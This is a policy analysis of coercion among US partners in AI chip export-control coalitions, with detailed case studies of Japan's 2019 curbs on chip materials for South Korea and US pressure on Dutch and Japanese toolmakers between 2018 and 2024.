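# Coercion between partners in US-led chip coalitions

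## Chip coalitions and what coercion between partners means

The United States restricts China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It cannot do so alone, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what a chip plant needs. A chip coalition is any formal or informal arrangement through which the United States and other governments coordinate chip supply or chip export controls. Partners are the governments that cooperate with the United States in such an arrangement, whether or not they are treaty allies.

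The coalition's joint controls are parallel restrictions on exports to China, which each government imposes under its own law rather than under a common treaty. A separate, non-binding declaration, Pax Silica, covers cooperation on supply chains. Otherwise, the partners coordinate through diplomacy. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes how the United States persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, after a surge in sales to China. Some policymakers and executives in Tokyo worried that Beijing would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose Chinese customers.

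Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to make another government change its policy. Partners in a chip coalition can coerce one another because each depends on goods that another could withhold.

### Who supplies what

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip with specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry coats a polished silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines deposit thin films, etch material away and check the result, and the foundry repeats the cycle for each of the chip's many layers. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

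Few firms can do any one of these jobs. The shares below for tools and materials come from *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but takes these figures largely from industry trackers. Foundry revenue comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and memory from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The economist Piyush Akimitsu compiled the figures for software, AI processors and packaging in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is.

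| Product or step | Leading suppliers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI processors | One firm, 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking tools (ten largest makers) | US 43.7%, Netherlands 27.7%, Japan 24.1%, China 4.4% | Q3 2025 | Tung |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 2026 | Tung |
| High-end photoresist | Four Japanese firms, about 75% | 2026 | Tung |
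| Foundry revenue | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Some of these numbers depend on how the market is defined. Japanese producers hold about 91 percent of the market for photoresist of all grades, according to a Nikkei figure that TrendForce cites. TSMC's 72.5 percent covers both old and new kinds of chip, so it probably understates the company's share of the newest. The country breakdown for design software is older. American companies accounted for 68 percent of the value added in design software and reusable circuit designs in 2022, according to an estimate that Tung reproduces.

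None of these countries could build an AI chip alone. American designers need TSMC, which needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresist and American etching tools. Each is a chokepoint, meaning a product or service that few suppliers offer and buyers cannot replace quickly.

Measuring market concentration by firm can understate a government's power. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026 scores about 3,900 (50² + 33² + 18²). But SK Hynix and Samsung, which together hold 83% of the market, are both South Korean, so the score by country is about 7,200 (83² + 18²). The country score is better for judging coercion because the South Korean government could restrict both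 firms' exports.

Akimitsu also explains why the danger lies in losing an input and not in paying more for it. Let θ be an input's share of a product's total cost. A small rise in the input's price then raises the product's cost in proportion to θ:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

where C is the product's unit cost and p the input's price. If a chemical makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1 percent to that cost, which a chipmaker can absorb. If the chemical does not arrive, there is no chip. Akimitsu applies the argument to minerals such as gallium, but it should hold for any cheap input without a ready substitute, photoresist included. A government that wants to hurt a buyer therefore has little use for a price rise. It has to stop the shipment, or make the buyer fear that it will.

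### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave this kind of power its current name, weaponized interdependence, in 2019. Global networks of finance, data and production run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over such a point can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Export licensing offers some of both, since the reviewing government learns from applications who is buying what.

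For two decades the United States was the main practitioner of economic coercion. In their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argued that this had changed, and that Washington was now seeing "others do unto it as it has eagerly done unto others". China is the clearest example. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. According to Akimitsu, Beijing began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

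The mechanism can work between partners as well as rivals. It requires legal authority over a supplier that the other side cannot replace, and the table shows that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have that authority. It is less certain that they would use it against a partner, because their own companies would also lose sales if they withheld goods.

### Export licences and the cost of waiting

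A government usually exercises this authority through an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer. In the United States, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey report from a Washington think tank, sets out the timetable. The bureau has nine days for a first review. It may then refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second one. The bureau must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, though the count pauses in a few situations, such as when the bureau is waiting for an answer from the applicant.

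Officials also follow a review policy, which sets whether they should lean towards approving or denying a licence application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the bureau moved certain AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips, but they now had a real chance of getting one.

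Slow export approval can hurt a buyer even when the approval is eventually granted. Suppose a chip plant holds 60 days' stock of a chemical and its supplier's government takes 90 days to approve the next shipment. The plant then stands idle for 30 days. It could hold more stock, but that ties up money, and some chemicals degrade in storage. Delay also suits a government that does not want to admit to making a threat, because the buyer has no decision to protest while the application is under review.

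US licensing has slowed considerably, though sources differ on how much. The average review took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business as a result. But the survey had only 31 respondents, reached through trade associations that want faster licensing. Many of them sell to China, and reviews of those sales take longest. The senators' average is therefore the better guide to the system as a whole, though a chip exporter with difficult cases may face delays closer to those in the survey. Respondents who knew of foreign timelines said most allied governments finish reviews within 60 days.

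### US authority over goods made abroad

Two rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* extend US licensing beyond goods that leave American ports. Without them, Washington would have much less leverage over its partners.

Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*, only American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards that share. For example, a $10 million Japanese machine bound for China might contain $4 million of American parts. If $2 million of those parts would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 20 percent and the rule does not cover the machine. If Washington then puts another $1 million of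 the parts under control, the share rises to 30 percent and the machine comes under US authority, even though the machine itself has not changed.

For some chipmaking tools bound for China, US export rules set no minimum for American content, so a single listed American chip inside a tool can be enough to bring it under those rules. For one class of equipment for advanced chips, the regulation restores the ordinary minimum if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. This small equivalence exemption releases countries from US extraterritorial rules if they apply similar controls themselves, which gives partners a reason to copy American lists.

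Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, whatever share of the product is American. A Dutch machine that sells for $10 million, for example, might contain one $5 control chip from a Taiwanese plant that uses American tools. The chip makes up 0.00005 percent of the machine's price, and because it is not of US origin, it adds nothing to the de minimis count. Yet one version of the rule brings the whole machine under US authority if the machine is of a listed type and the seller knows it is going to an advanced chip plant in China or to certain blacklisted firms. Since American companies make over two-fifths of the world's chipmaking tools, few chips come from a plant without them.

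A shipment under US authority needs a licence only if other parts of the regulations require one. A company that follows US rules must still obey the laws of its own country. A Dutch exporter may need permission from both the Dutch and US governments for the same sale, and the two may disagree.

### Four reasons partners harm each other

Governments hurt their partners' chip industries for several reasons, and public argument tends to call all of it coercion.

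A government sometimes withholds a chipmaking material or machine to win concessions in a dispute unrelated to chips, such as one over a court case, a tariff or territory. It targets chips because the other side is vulnerable there. Japan's 2019 curbs on chip materials for South Korea raised the possibility of such coercion between two US allies.

Pressure to join controls on China is different because it concerns the partner's own chip exports and the two governments may share the aim. It still counts as coercion if it comes with a threat, but not if it relies on persuasion alone. Much of the argument over American conduct is about where persuasion becomes coercion. The controls also cost some partners more than others, because their firms sell far more to China. Park argues that Washington should acknowledge those costs and offset them if it wants the controls to last.

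A government can protect its own industry without demanding anything from its partners. A tariff or subsidy may reduce orders at a partner's factories, but the partner cannot end it by changing its foreign policy. A tariff becomes coercion only when a government offers to lift it in return for something. In January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds as those it had just made easier to license for export to China. The tariffs might have been meant to help domestic factories, raise revenue or strengthen the US position in a later negotiation.

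Partners can also be harmed by accident. Licences for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics. Current and former insiders blamed closer control from the top and the loss of nearly a fifth of the rulemaking and licensing staff. A person familiar with the bureau disputed parts of this and attributed last year's fall in processed licences partly to a government shutdown and fewer applications. On either account, the slowdown hit several friendly countries at once and nobody asked them for anything, which suggests muddle rather than coercion. But according to the same report, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler can block almost any licence, so an accidental delay could become a threat if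 someone in his position decided which applications moved forward.

The instrument alone rarely shows what kind of case it is. A delayed licence fits all four descriptions, and governments seldom admit to the one that reflects worst on them. Better evidence is whether the sender made a demand and what it concerned, whether the measure singled out one partner, and whether the sender eased it when that partner gave way. This report uses these tests to sort the cases that follow, though several involved mixed motives.

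## Japan's 2019 curbs on chip materials for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan's trade ministry, METI, tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. The buyers included Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips. Japan and South Korea were both US treaty allies and had quarrelled for decades about Japan's colonial rule of Korea from 1910 to 1945. Unlike the 2019 dispute, earlier flare-ups had left official economic and security ties alone, as Klingner and Walters (2019) observed in *The U.S. Must Limit Damage from the Japan–South Korea Trade Dispute*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation think tank.

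### From bulk to individual licences

The three materials were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic for displays). Until 4 July 2019, Japanese companies could ship them to South Korea under a bulk licence, which lasts up to three years, covers many sales and leaves most of the checking to the exporter. From that date, they needed an individual licence for each contract.

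CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a defence of the measure by a Japanese trade-control body, describes the checks involved. The exporter had to submit the contract and a certificate that committed the buyer not to use the material for military purposes and to ask before re-exporting it. Officials then checked the buyer, its stock-keeping and the route the goods would take.

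On 2 August the cabinet also voted to remove South Korea from Japan's list of trusted destinations, with effect from 28 August. South Korea was the first country to lose that status, according to the Inquirer's *Japan ramps up row with South Korea, removing favored export status*. The immediate effect was limited. Exporters lost the easiest kind of bulk licence, but those with strict internal controls could use another kind, and CISTEC (2019) pointed out in a separate note that no products beyond the original three now needed individual licences.

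Delisting widened METI's discretion by bringing South Korea under Japan's catch-all controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted product if the exporter knows of a weapons risk or METI tells it to apply. METI could therefore extend licensing to almost any industrial product, one transaction at a time, without another cabinet decision. South Korean officials objected to this power, judging by the summary of their case in CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea’s Draft*. They also warned that reviews of more than 90 days would empty chipmakers' stocks and halt production.

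A ministry official told the Associated Press (2019) that approvals would take 90 days on average, while CISTEC insisted that applications without problems would move faster. According to METI's timeline, the first approval came on 8 August, five weeks after the rule took effect. But in July a chipmaker could not know how long its next shipment would take, so it had to plan for a possible shortage.

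That uncertainty gave Japan leverage without a ban, which would have immediately deprived Japanese suppliers of their customers. METI could let trade continue and later slow or refuse particular contracts.

### Court rulings and security claims

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker, now called Nippon Steel, to pay 100 million won (about $88,000) to each of four plaintiffs who had worked for it as forced labourers under colonial rule. A similar ruling against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries followed in November. Japan argued that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims, and asked for arbitration. Seoul refused, saying it had to respect the independence of its courts.

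South Korea called the export curbs retaliation for the rulings. Japan denied this, citing poor management of sensitive exports and three years without proper talks on export controls. But its trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, mentioned the labour dispute when announcing the curbs, according to Reuters' *Japan, South Korea fail to mend dispute with frosty meeting*. South Korea said it had found 156 unauthorised exports of strategic goods since 2015, none involving North Korea, and proposed an investigation by UN experts.

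### What happened to trade

South Korea depended on Japan much more for some of the three materials than for others. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), a study for a Japanese economic research institute, provides the best evidence on this dependence and on the effects of the curbs. The table combines the study's figures with CISTEC's account of which grades needed individual licences.

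| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Grades under individual licence | Japanese exports to South Korea after the curbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 88% | Advanced grades, such as those for EUV | No fall found |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Most chip-grade material | Down 88% by value |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | Some advanced grades | No fall found |

Other sources give higher shares. *Bolstering and Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Su Hyun Lee, 2023) cites South Korean trade-association data that put Japan's 2019 share at 92 percent for photoresist and 44 percent for hydrogen fluoride. For polyimide, Klingner and Walters give 85 percent, four times the figure in the table. The customs category that Makioka and Zhang use for polyimide includes many ordinary plastics, so it probably understates South Korea's dependence on the grades that mattered.

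To isolate the effect of the curbs, Makioka and Zhang used a difference-in-differences design. They took monthly data from January 2017 to May 2021 and asked whether Japanese exports of the three materials to South Korea changed after July 2019 relative to Japan's exports of the same materials to other countries and its exports of other products. In simplified form, they estimated:

ln X = β₁ (Korea × hydrogen fluoride × after) + β₂ (Korea × other two materials × after) + fixed effects + error

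Here X is the value of Japanese exports of a product to a country in a given month. The fixed effects remove anything that affected all of a country's purchases that month, such as a pandemic lockdown, and anything that affected all sales of that product. They also remove lasting differences between markets. The estimate of β₁ was −2.111, which means hydrogen fluoride exports fell by 87.9 percent (e^−2.111 − 1 = −0.879). The estimate for the other two materials was positive, so there was no sign of a fall.

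The quantity of hydrogen fluoride fell even further, by 97.5 percent, while the value per kilogram of the remaining shipments rose almost fivefold. Perhaps the cheaper grades stopped and the purest ones continued, which would help explain how chip plants kept running. Because the curbs covered only a few products, ordinary significance tests can overstate the certainty of the results, so Makioka and Zhang also compared South Korea's imports with a weighted mix of other trade flows that had moved similarly before July 2019. They found the same pattern.

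The photoresist result is harder to interpret. Resist for EUV lithography was a small part of the customs category in 2019, so the total might not show a disruption to it. Buyers also stocked up in July, and imports then dipped for several months before recovering. On 20 December METI let exporters use three-year bulk licences again for some photoresist sales.

South Korea found some hydrogen fluoride elsewhere. Imports from the United States rose by 282 percent and those from Taiwan by 144 percent, relative to the comparison group. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States nearly doubled over the same period, so some Japanese material may have reached South Korea through the United States. But in 2018 South Korea had bought only about $9 million of hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and $0.6 million from the United States, compared with $73 million from Japan. At those values,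 the estimates imply that South Korea lost about $64 million a year in imports from Japan and gained about $15 million from the other two. Domestic production, existing stocks and lower use of cheaper grades would have had to cover most of the gap.

The curbs also hurt Japanese suppliers. Makioka and Zhang collected the accounts of four Japanese parent companies that made the materials and had South Korean subsidiaries. The parent companies' sales grew by an average of 16.3 percent in 2018, then fell by 0.7 percent in 2019 and 7.9 percent in 2020. Four firms are too few for a formal test, and the pandemic also affected sales in 2020. Japan imposed the curbs in July 2019 despite the prospect of lost sales.

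### Washington and the intelligence pact

The United States had defence treaties with both countries and at first stayed out of the dispute. Reynolds and Furukawa report in *Japan, South Korea Spar Over Trade Talks as U.S. Stays Away* that David Stilwell, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, said in July that he would not mediate. Klingner and Walters report that Stilwell told South Korean officials that taking one side would mean losing the other, and that President Trump complained that getting involved would be a full-time job. They contrast this approach with that of the Obama administration, which had privately pressed both governments before they reached a 2015 agreement over women whom Japan's wartime military had forced into sexual slavery.

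By the end of July, American officials were urging a "standstill agreement" to give Japan and South Korea time to negotiate, according to Business Recorder's *US urges Japan, South Korea to look at 'standstill agreement'*. Japan still removed South Korea from its trusted list a few days later.

Seoul escalated the dispute on 22 August by announcing that it would leave the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), under which the two countries had shared military intelligence since 2016, chiefly about North Korea. A South Korean security official said that Japan's delisting had caused a "grave change" in security cooperation, according to DW's *South Korea scraps intelligence sharing with Japan* (2019). Seoul's position had some logic, since Japan had just declared that it could not fully trust South Korea with sensitive goods. METI rejected the connection and called the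 licensing change a domestic measure on "an entirely different level" from an intelligence agreement.

The announcement gave the United States its own stake in the dispute. Washington had reportedly pushed hard for the pact in 2016 and relied on it for three-way defence cooperation. The Pentagon expressed "strong concern and disappointment". Victor Cha, a Korea specialist at CSIS, warned in *The Meaning of GSOMIA Termination* that a move aimed at Japan would also weaken South Korea's alliance with the United States.

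The threat to leave the pact was risky for Seoul because it drew heavy American pressure on South Korea. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, credits Secretary of State Mike Pompeo with a pivotal role in persuading South Korea to stay. On 22 November, six hours before the pact was due to expire, Seoul "conditionally" suspended its withdrawal. It also paused a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on export controls, The AsiaN (2019) reported. Some South Koreans resented the outcome. NPR (2019) quoted a columnist who argued that Washington had called the dispute a bilateral matter and then taken Tokyo's side by demanding that Seoul remain in the pact.

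South Korea's threat to end its intelligence-sharing pact with Japan drew in the United States and restarted negotiations, but Seoul got only part of what it wanted. The export-control talks took place on 16 December, and METI eased the photoresist rule four days later. However, South Korea had made the pact's future depend on the end of the curbs and its return to the trusted list, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and neither happened for more than three years. South Korea's foreign minister kept the option to end the pact at any time, as the South China Morning Post's *Seoul extends intelligence-sharing pact GSOMIA with Tokyo, to Washington’s relief* reported, but Seoul did not use it.

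Having a shared ally therefore did not prevent coercion in this case, but the ally helped contain the dispute once it threatened something the ally needed. Washington might act sooner in a similar dispute today, because American AI companies depend on South Korean memory chips. But the Americans would be protecting their own supply and might not care much who started the dispute.

### The settlement of 2023

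The remaining curbs lasted until South Korea's politics changed. Yoon Suk-yeol, who won the presidency in 2022, wanted better relations with Japan and closer alignment with the United States. On 6 March 2023, his government announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the forced-labour plaintiffs, which spared the Japanese companies paying. The two governments issued a joint message on the export restrictions the same day and held talks on them from 14 to 16 March, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan "Korea, Reinstated on White List*.

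Immediately after the leaders met that month, Japan agreed to lift the restrictions and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) returned all three materials to bulk licensing on 23 March. Japan's cabinet approved South Korea's return to the trusted list on 27 June, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023).

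This sequence is the strongest evidence that the curbs were coercion. Japan had threatened "responsive measures" over the rulings in the labour cases, singled out South Korea, and restored bulk licences within three weeks of a settlement that protected Japanese companies. However, it had never said that South Korea must resolve the cases to get its licences back. METI answered the charge of singling out South Korea by saying that no other Asian country had enjoyed the same preference.

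Japan's trade minister in 2023, Yasutoshi Nishimura, explained the timing of the relisting by saying that it followed "strict verification" of South Korea's export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Restores South Korea to White List After 4 Years*. Some facts support this explanation. Hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons, South Korea had admitted to illegal exports of other strategic goods, and the two ministries did discuss its controls. But METI lifted the curbs on the three materials a week after the March talks, with another round still to come in April. Japan probably had some real security concerns, but the court rulings probably determined when it acted on them and when it stopped.

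Japan's trade ministry, METI, referred to "inappropriate incidents" involving exports to South Korea but published no details, so outsiders could not check the claim. METI could plausibly say that details of smuggling cases were sensitive, but a government with no such cases could say the same. This is a particular problem for a chip coalition because its members use security licensing for their joint controls on China, which gives each of them an accepted legal tool that it could also use against a partner.

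It is hard to say whether the pressure worked. Japan got the protection it wanted for its companies, but only nearly four years later and from a South Korean president who had other reasons to seek a settlement. Moon Jae-in, who was president when the curbs began, never made that concession.

### How much harm the curbs did

People arguably made too much of the episode. In a master's thesis at Seoul National University, *Economic Sanctions of Japanese Government on Korea and Their Impacts*, Furusato (2020) found that no South Korean chip plant stopped production. Chipmakers had enough stock, and METI kept approving exports. The photoresist rule did not cover the grades that Samsung and SK Hynix used for their main memory products, and hydrogen fluoride was the easiest of the three materials to replace. Furusato argues that Japan chose its targets badly if it wanted to cripple the industry.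 Japan may have wanted to show that it could go further, or it may have miscalculated.

Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change in South Korea's chip exports after Japan's curbs. In July 2019 a South Korean research institute estimated that losing 30 percent of chip materials would cut the country's GDP by 2.2 percent, but no shortage close to that size occurred.

I would put less weight on the 2019 curbs as a guide to the next dispute. EUV lithography was only entering mass production in 2019. Chipmakers now use it for most of their leading products, so the same photoresist rule would affect much more of a plant's output. A government could also refuse licences instead of granting them.

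South Korea continued to treat the danger as real. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years on making them at home. It expanded the list to 338 products the following July. In September 2020 Samsung said it had begun using South Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

Much of the new supply still came from Japanese companies, which moved production abroad to keep their customers. Samsung bought photoresist from a Belgian joint venture part-owned by JSR, a Japanese supplier. Su Hyun Lee reports that Sumitomo Chemical's South Korean subsidiary spent 10 billion yen on a production line for EUV photoresist in 2021, and that another Japanese firm, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, decided to make it in Incheon, near Seoul. These moves still reduced Japan's leverage, because METI licenses goods that leave Japan and these materials no longer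 shipped from there. METI kept some leverage through its authority over exports of the underlying technology.

Japan's share of South Korea's imports of chipmaking inputs fell from 34.4 percent in 2018 to 24.9 percent in 2022, according to South Korean government figures that Lee cites. Those figures cover the pandemic and stop before the curbs ended, so they are not enough on their own to establish that the shift outlasted the dispute. Imports from Belgium are better evidence. Japan eased its photoresist rule in December 2019, but in early 2021 South Korea's imports from Belgium in the photoresist and polyimide categories were still about six times their 2017 level, relative to Makioka and Zhang's comparison group. A chipmaker that has tested and approved a new supplier has little reason to drop that supplier just because a licence has become easier to get.

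Seungjoo Lee's *High technology and economic statecraft* describes diversified supply and technological self-sufficiency as the core of South Korea's economic strategy. It traces both to Japan's curbs as well as to the pandemic, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and Chinese sanctions over a US missile-defence system.

The curbs also risked pushing South Korea towards China. Klingner and Walters feared in 2019 that it would buy more Chinese hydrogen fluoride, but Makioka and Zhang estimate that those imports rose by only about 7 percent relative to the comparison group. They did find a sixfold rise in South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix may have moved some production there to secure their materials. I find this less convincing, because these exports had already more than doubled between 2017 and the first half of 2019, before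 the curbs. If they are right, one US ally's pressure on another helped build up chip production in China.

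## US pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling certain chipmaking machines to China. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, and Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, stood to lose the most. US methods ranged from intelligence briefings to a threat to require US licenses for the two companies' exports.

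### The EUV licence of 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, its most advanced type, to a Chinese customer for $150 million. News reports identified the buyer as SMIC, China's leading foundry. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, the usual threshold under the de minimis rule. They did not, so Washington had no legal power to block the sale.

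With only persuasion left, US officials held at least four rounds of talks with their Dutch counterparts. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. On 18 July, Rutte received a classified intelligence report at the White House about what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it, which stopped the shipment without a public ban.

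Reuters' sources described heavy US lobbying but no threatened penalty, so it looks like persuasion rather than coercion. Dutch officials also had their own security reasons to restrict exports. In October 2020 an internal defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons one day. The same memo mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*).

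### October 2022 and the January understanding

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China. That requirement applied even to work on foreign machines with no American content.

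Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, points out that Washington imposed the controls without prior agreement from its allies. American toolmakers therefore gave up sales and repair work that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still take. A US official told Reuters at the time that the controls would lose effectiveness if other countries did not join.

In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal deal, which Rogowsky describes as a "mutual understanding" of each country's priorities. They did not publish its terms. Secrecy probably made it easier for The Hague and Tokyo to deny that they were joining a campaign against China, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether either government later broke a promise or had never made one.

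Japan had political reasons to accept American pressure to limit its equipment exports. In an interview in Chip Capitols' *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*, Kazuto Suzuki, a professor who advises Japan's trade ministry, called the pressure a "good excuse" for Tokyo to limit them. He thought Japan hid behind the United States too much when confronting China.

### What the Dutch and Japanese rules covered

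Both governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan began licensing 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July under a 1949 trade law. The Netherlands followed in September, using Article 9 of the EU's export-control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security. Suzuki said Japan had never before restricted a product without a decision by an international export-control regime. The main regime for such goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires unanimity, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls.

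Neither country named China as the target, and their rules were weaker than the American ones. Allen and Goldston identify several gaps:

- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese chip plants, as long as they supplied no controlled goods.
- Neither government publicly blacklisted Chinese chip firms, as the United States did.
- Japan did not adopt a presumption that it would deny licences for China, according to a Reuters report from July 2023.

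Dutch export controls left much of the servicing of chipmaking machines unrestricted. These machines need regular repair, spare parts and software updates, so a company that keeps servicing them helps its Chinese customers even after it stops selling them new ones. The Dutch government could license exports of controlled spare parts, but it had no equivalent of the American rule on what engineers do inside a Chinese plant. The controls also didn't cover many older DUV lithography machines.

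Chinese companies stocked up before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. Their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston blame the partners' slow start, but the United States gave Chinese buyers ample warning by announcing its own rules nine months before Japan's took effect and eleven months before the Dutch ones. If the United States had waited for an agreement, however, Chinese firms could have bought American tools in the meantime.

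### The 2024 threat

The US government spent 2024 trying to close these gaps. In April it was urging the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In June, American officials visited the Netherlands and Japan to ask for wider controls, as Silicon UK's *US To Exempt Allies From Expanded China Chip Equipment Export Rules* reports.

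American pressure became coercion when the Biden administration told officials in Tokyo and The Hague that it might use the foreign direct product rule to put their companies' exports under US licensing if they did not tighten their own controls. The threat, which Quartz reported citing Bloomberg, became public on 17 July 2024. Allies saw it as "draconian", according to Semafor's *US weighs stricter controls on Chinese semiconductors* (2024), and did not want to change their policies before the US election in November.

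Rogowsky puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about 15 percent in the years before the Dutch controls. By the second quarter of 2024 it was nearly half, according to Bloomberg's *ASML’s China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024). Capital Brief's *China warns Japan of severe retaliation over chip controls* reported that Chinese imports of chip equipment reached a record of almost $26 billion in the first seven months of that year. Because the partial controls had left the most lucrative sales open, each further restriction required a larger sacrifice from the partners than the last.

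The US campaign was about both security and who would bear the commercial cost. American toolmakers wanted Washington to pressure allies, and had suggested warning them that companies would face extra licensing if they kept serving Chinese customers that US firms could not. In August, two members of Congress from California, home to much of the industry, urged the administration to use "all forms of leverage available" and said they would support tariffs on competing tools from allied countries if necessary.

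Two weeks after the threat became public, the administration was planning to exempt the countries it had threatened. A draft rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ, *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. On the day of the report, ASML's shares rose 6.5 percent in the morning and Tokyo Electron's closed up 7.4 percent. The plans could still change, and in early September a senior official said that the administration preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the rule.

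### Chinese threats and Japanese minerals

Senior Chinese officials also repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, according to unnamed sources cited by Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals essential for making cars. Officials took the concern seriously because Toyota had invested in TSMC's new Japanese plant and had a say in chip policy.

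China had already suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 after a clash in disputed waters, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. American officials responded by working with Japan on a plan to secure enough minerals, which was the closest thing to compensation in the reported talks.

Suzuki, a university professor, played down the danger, saying that China used economic coercion whether or not Japan gave it a reason. Toyota had more to lose than Suzuki did, and a government can worry about retaliation without basing its policy on that worry. In the Netherlands, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, warned that Beijing "won't just swallow this". According to Rogowsky, Dutch officials worried that the Netherlands would be the only EU country openly aligned against China and pushed for a common European approach.

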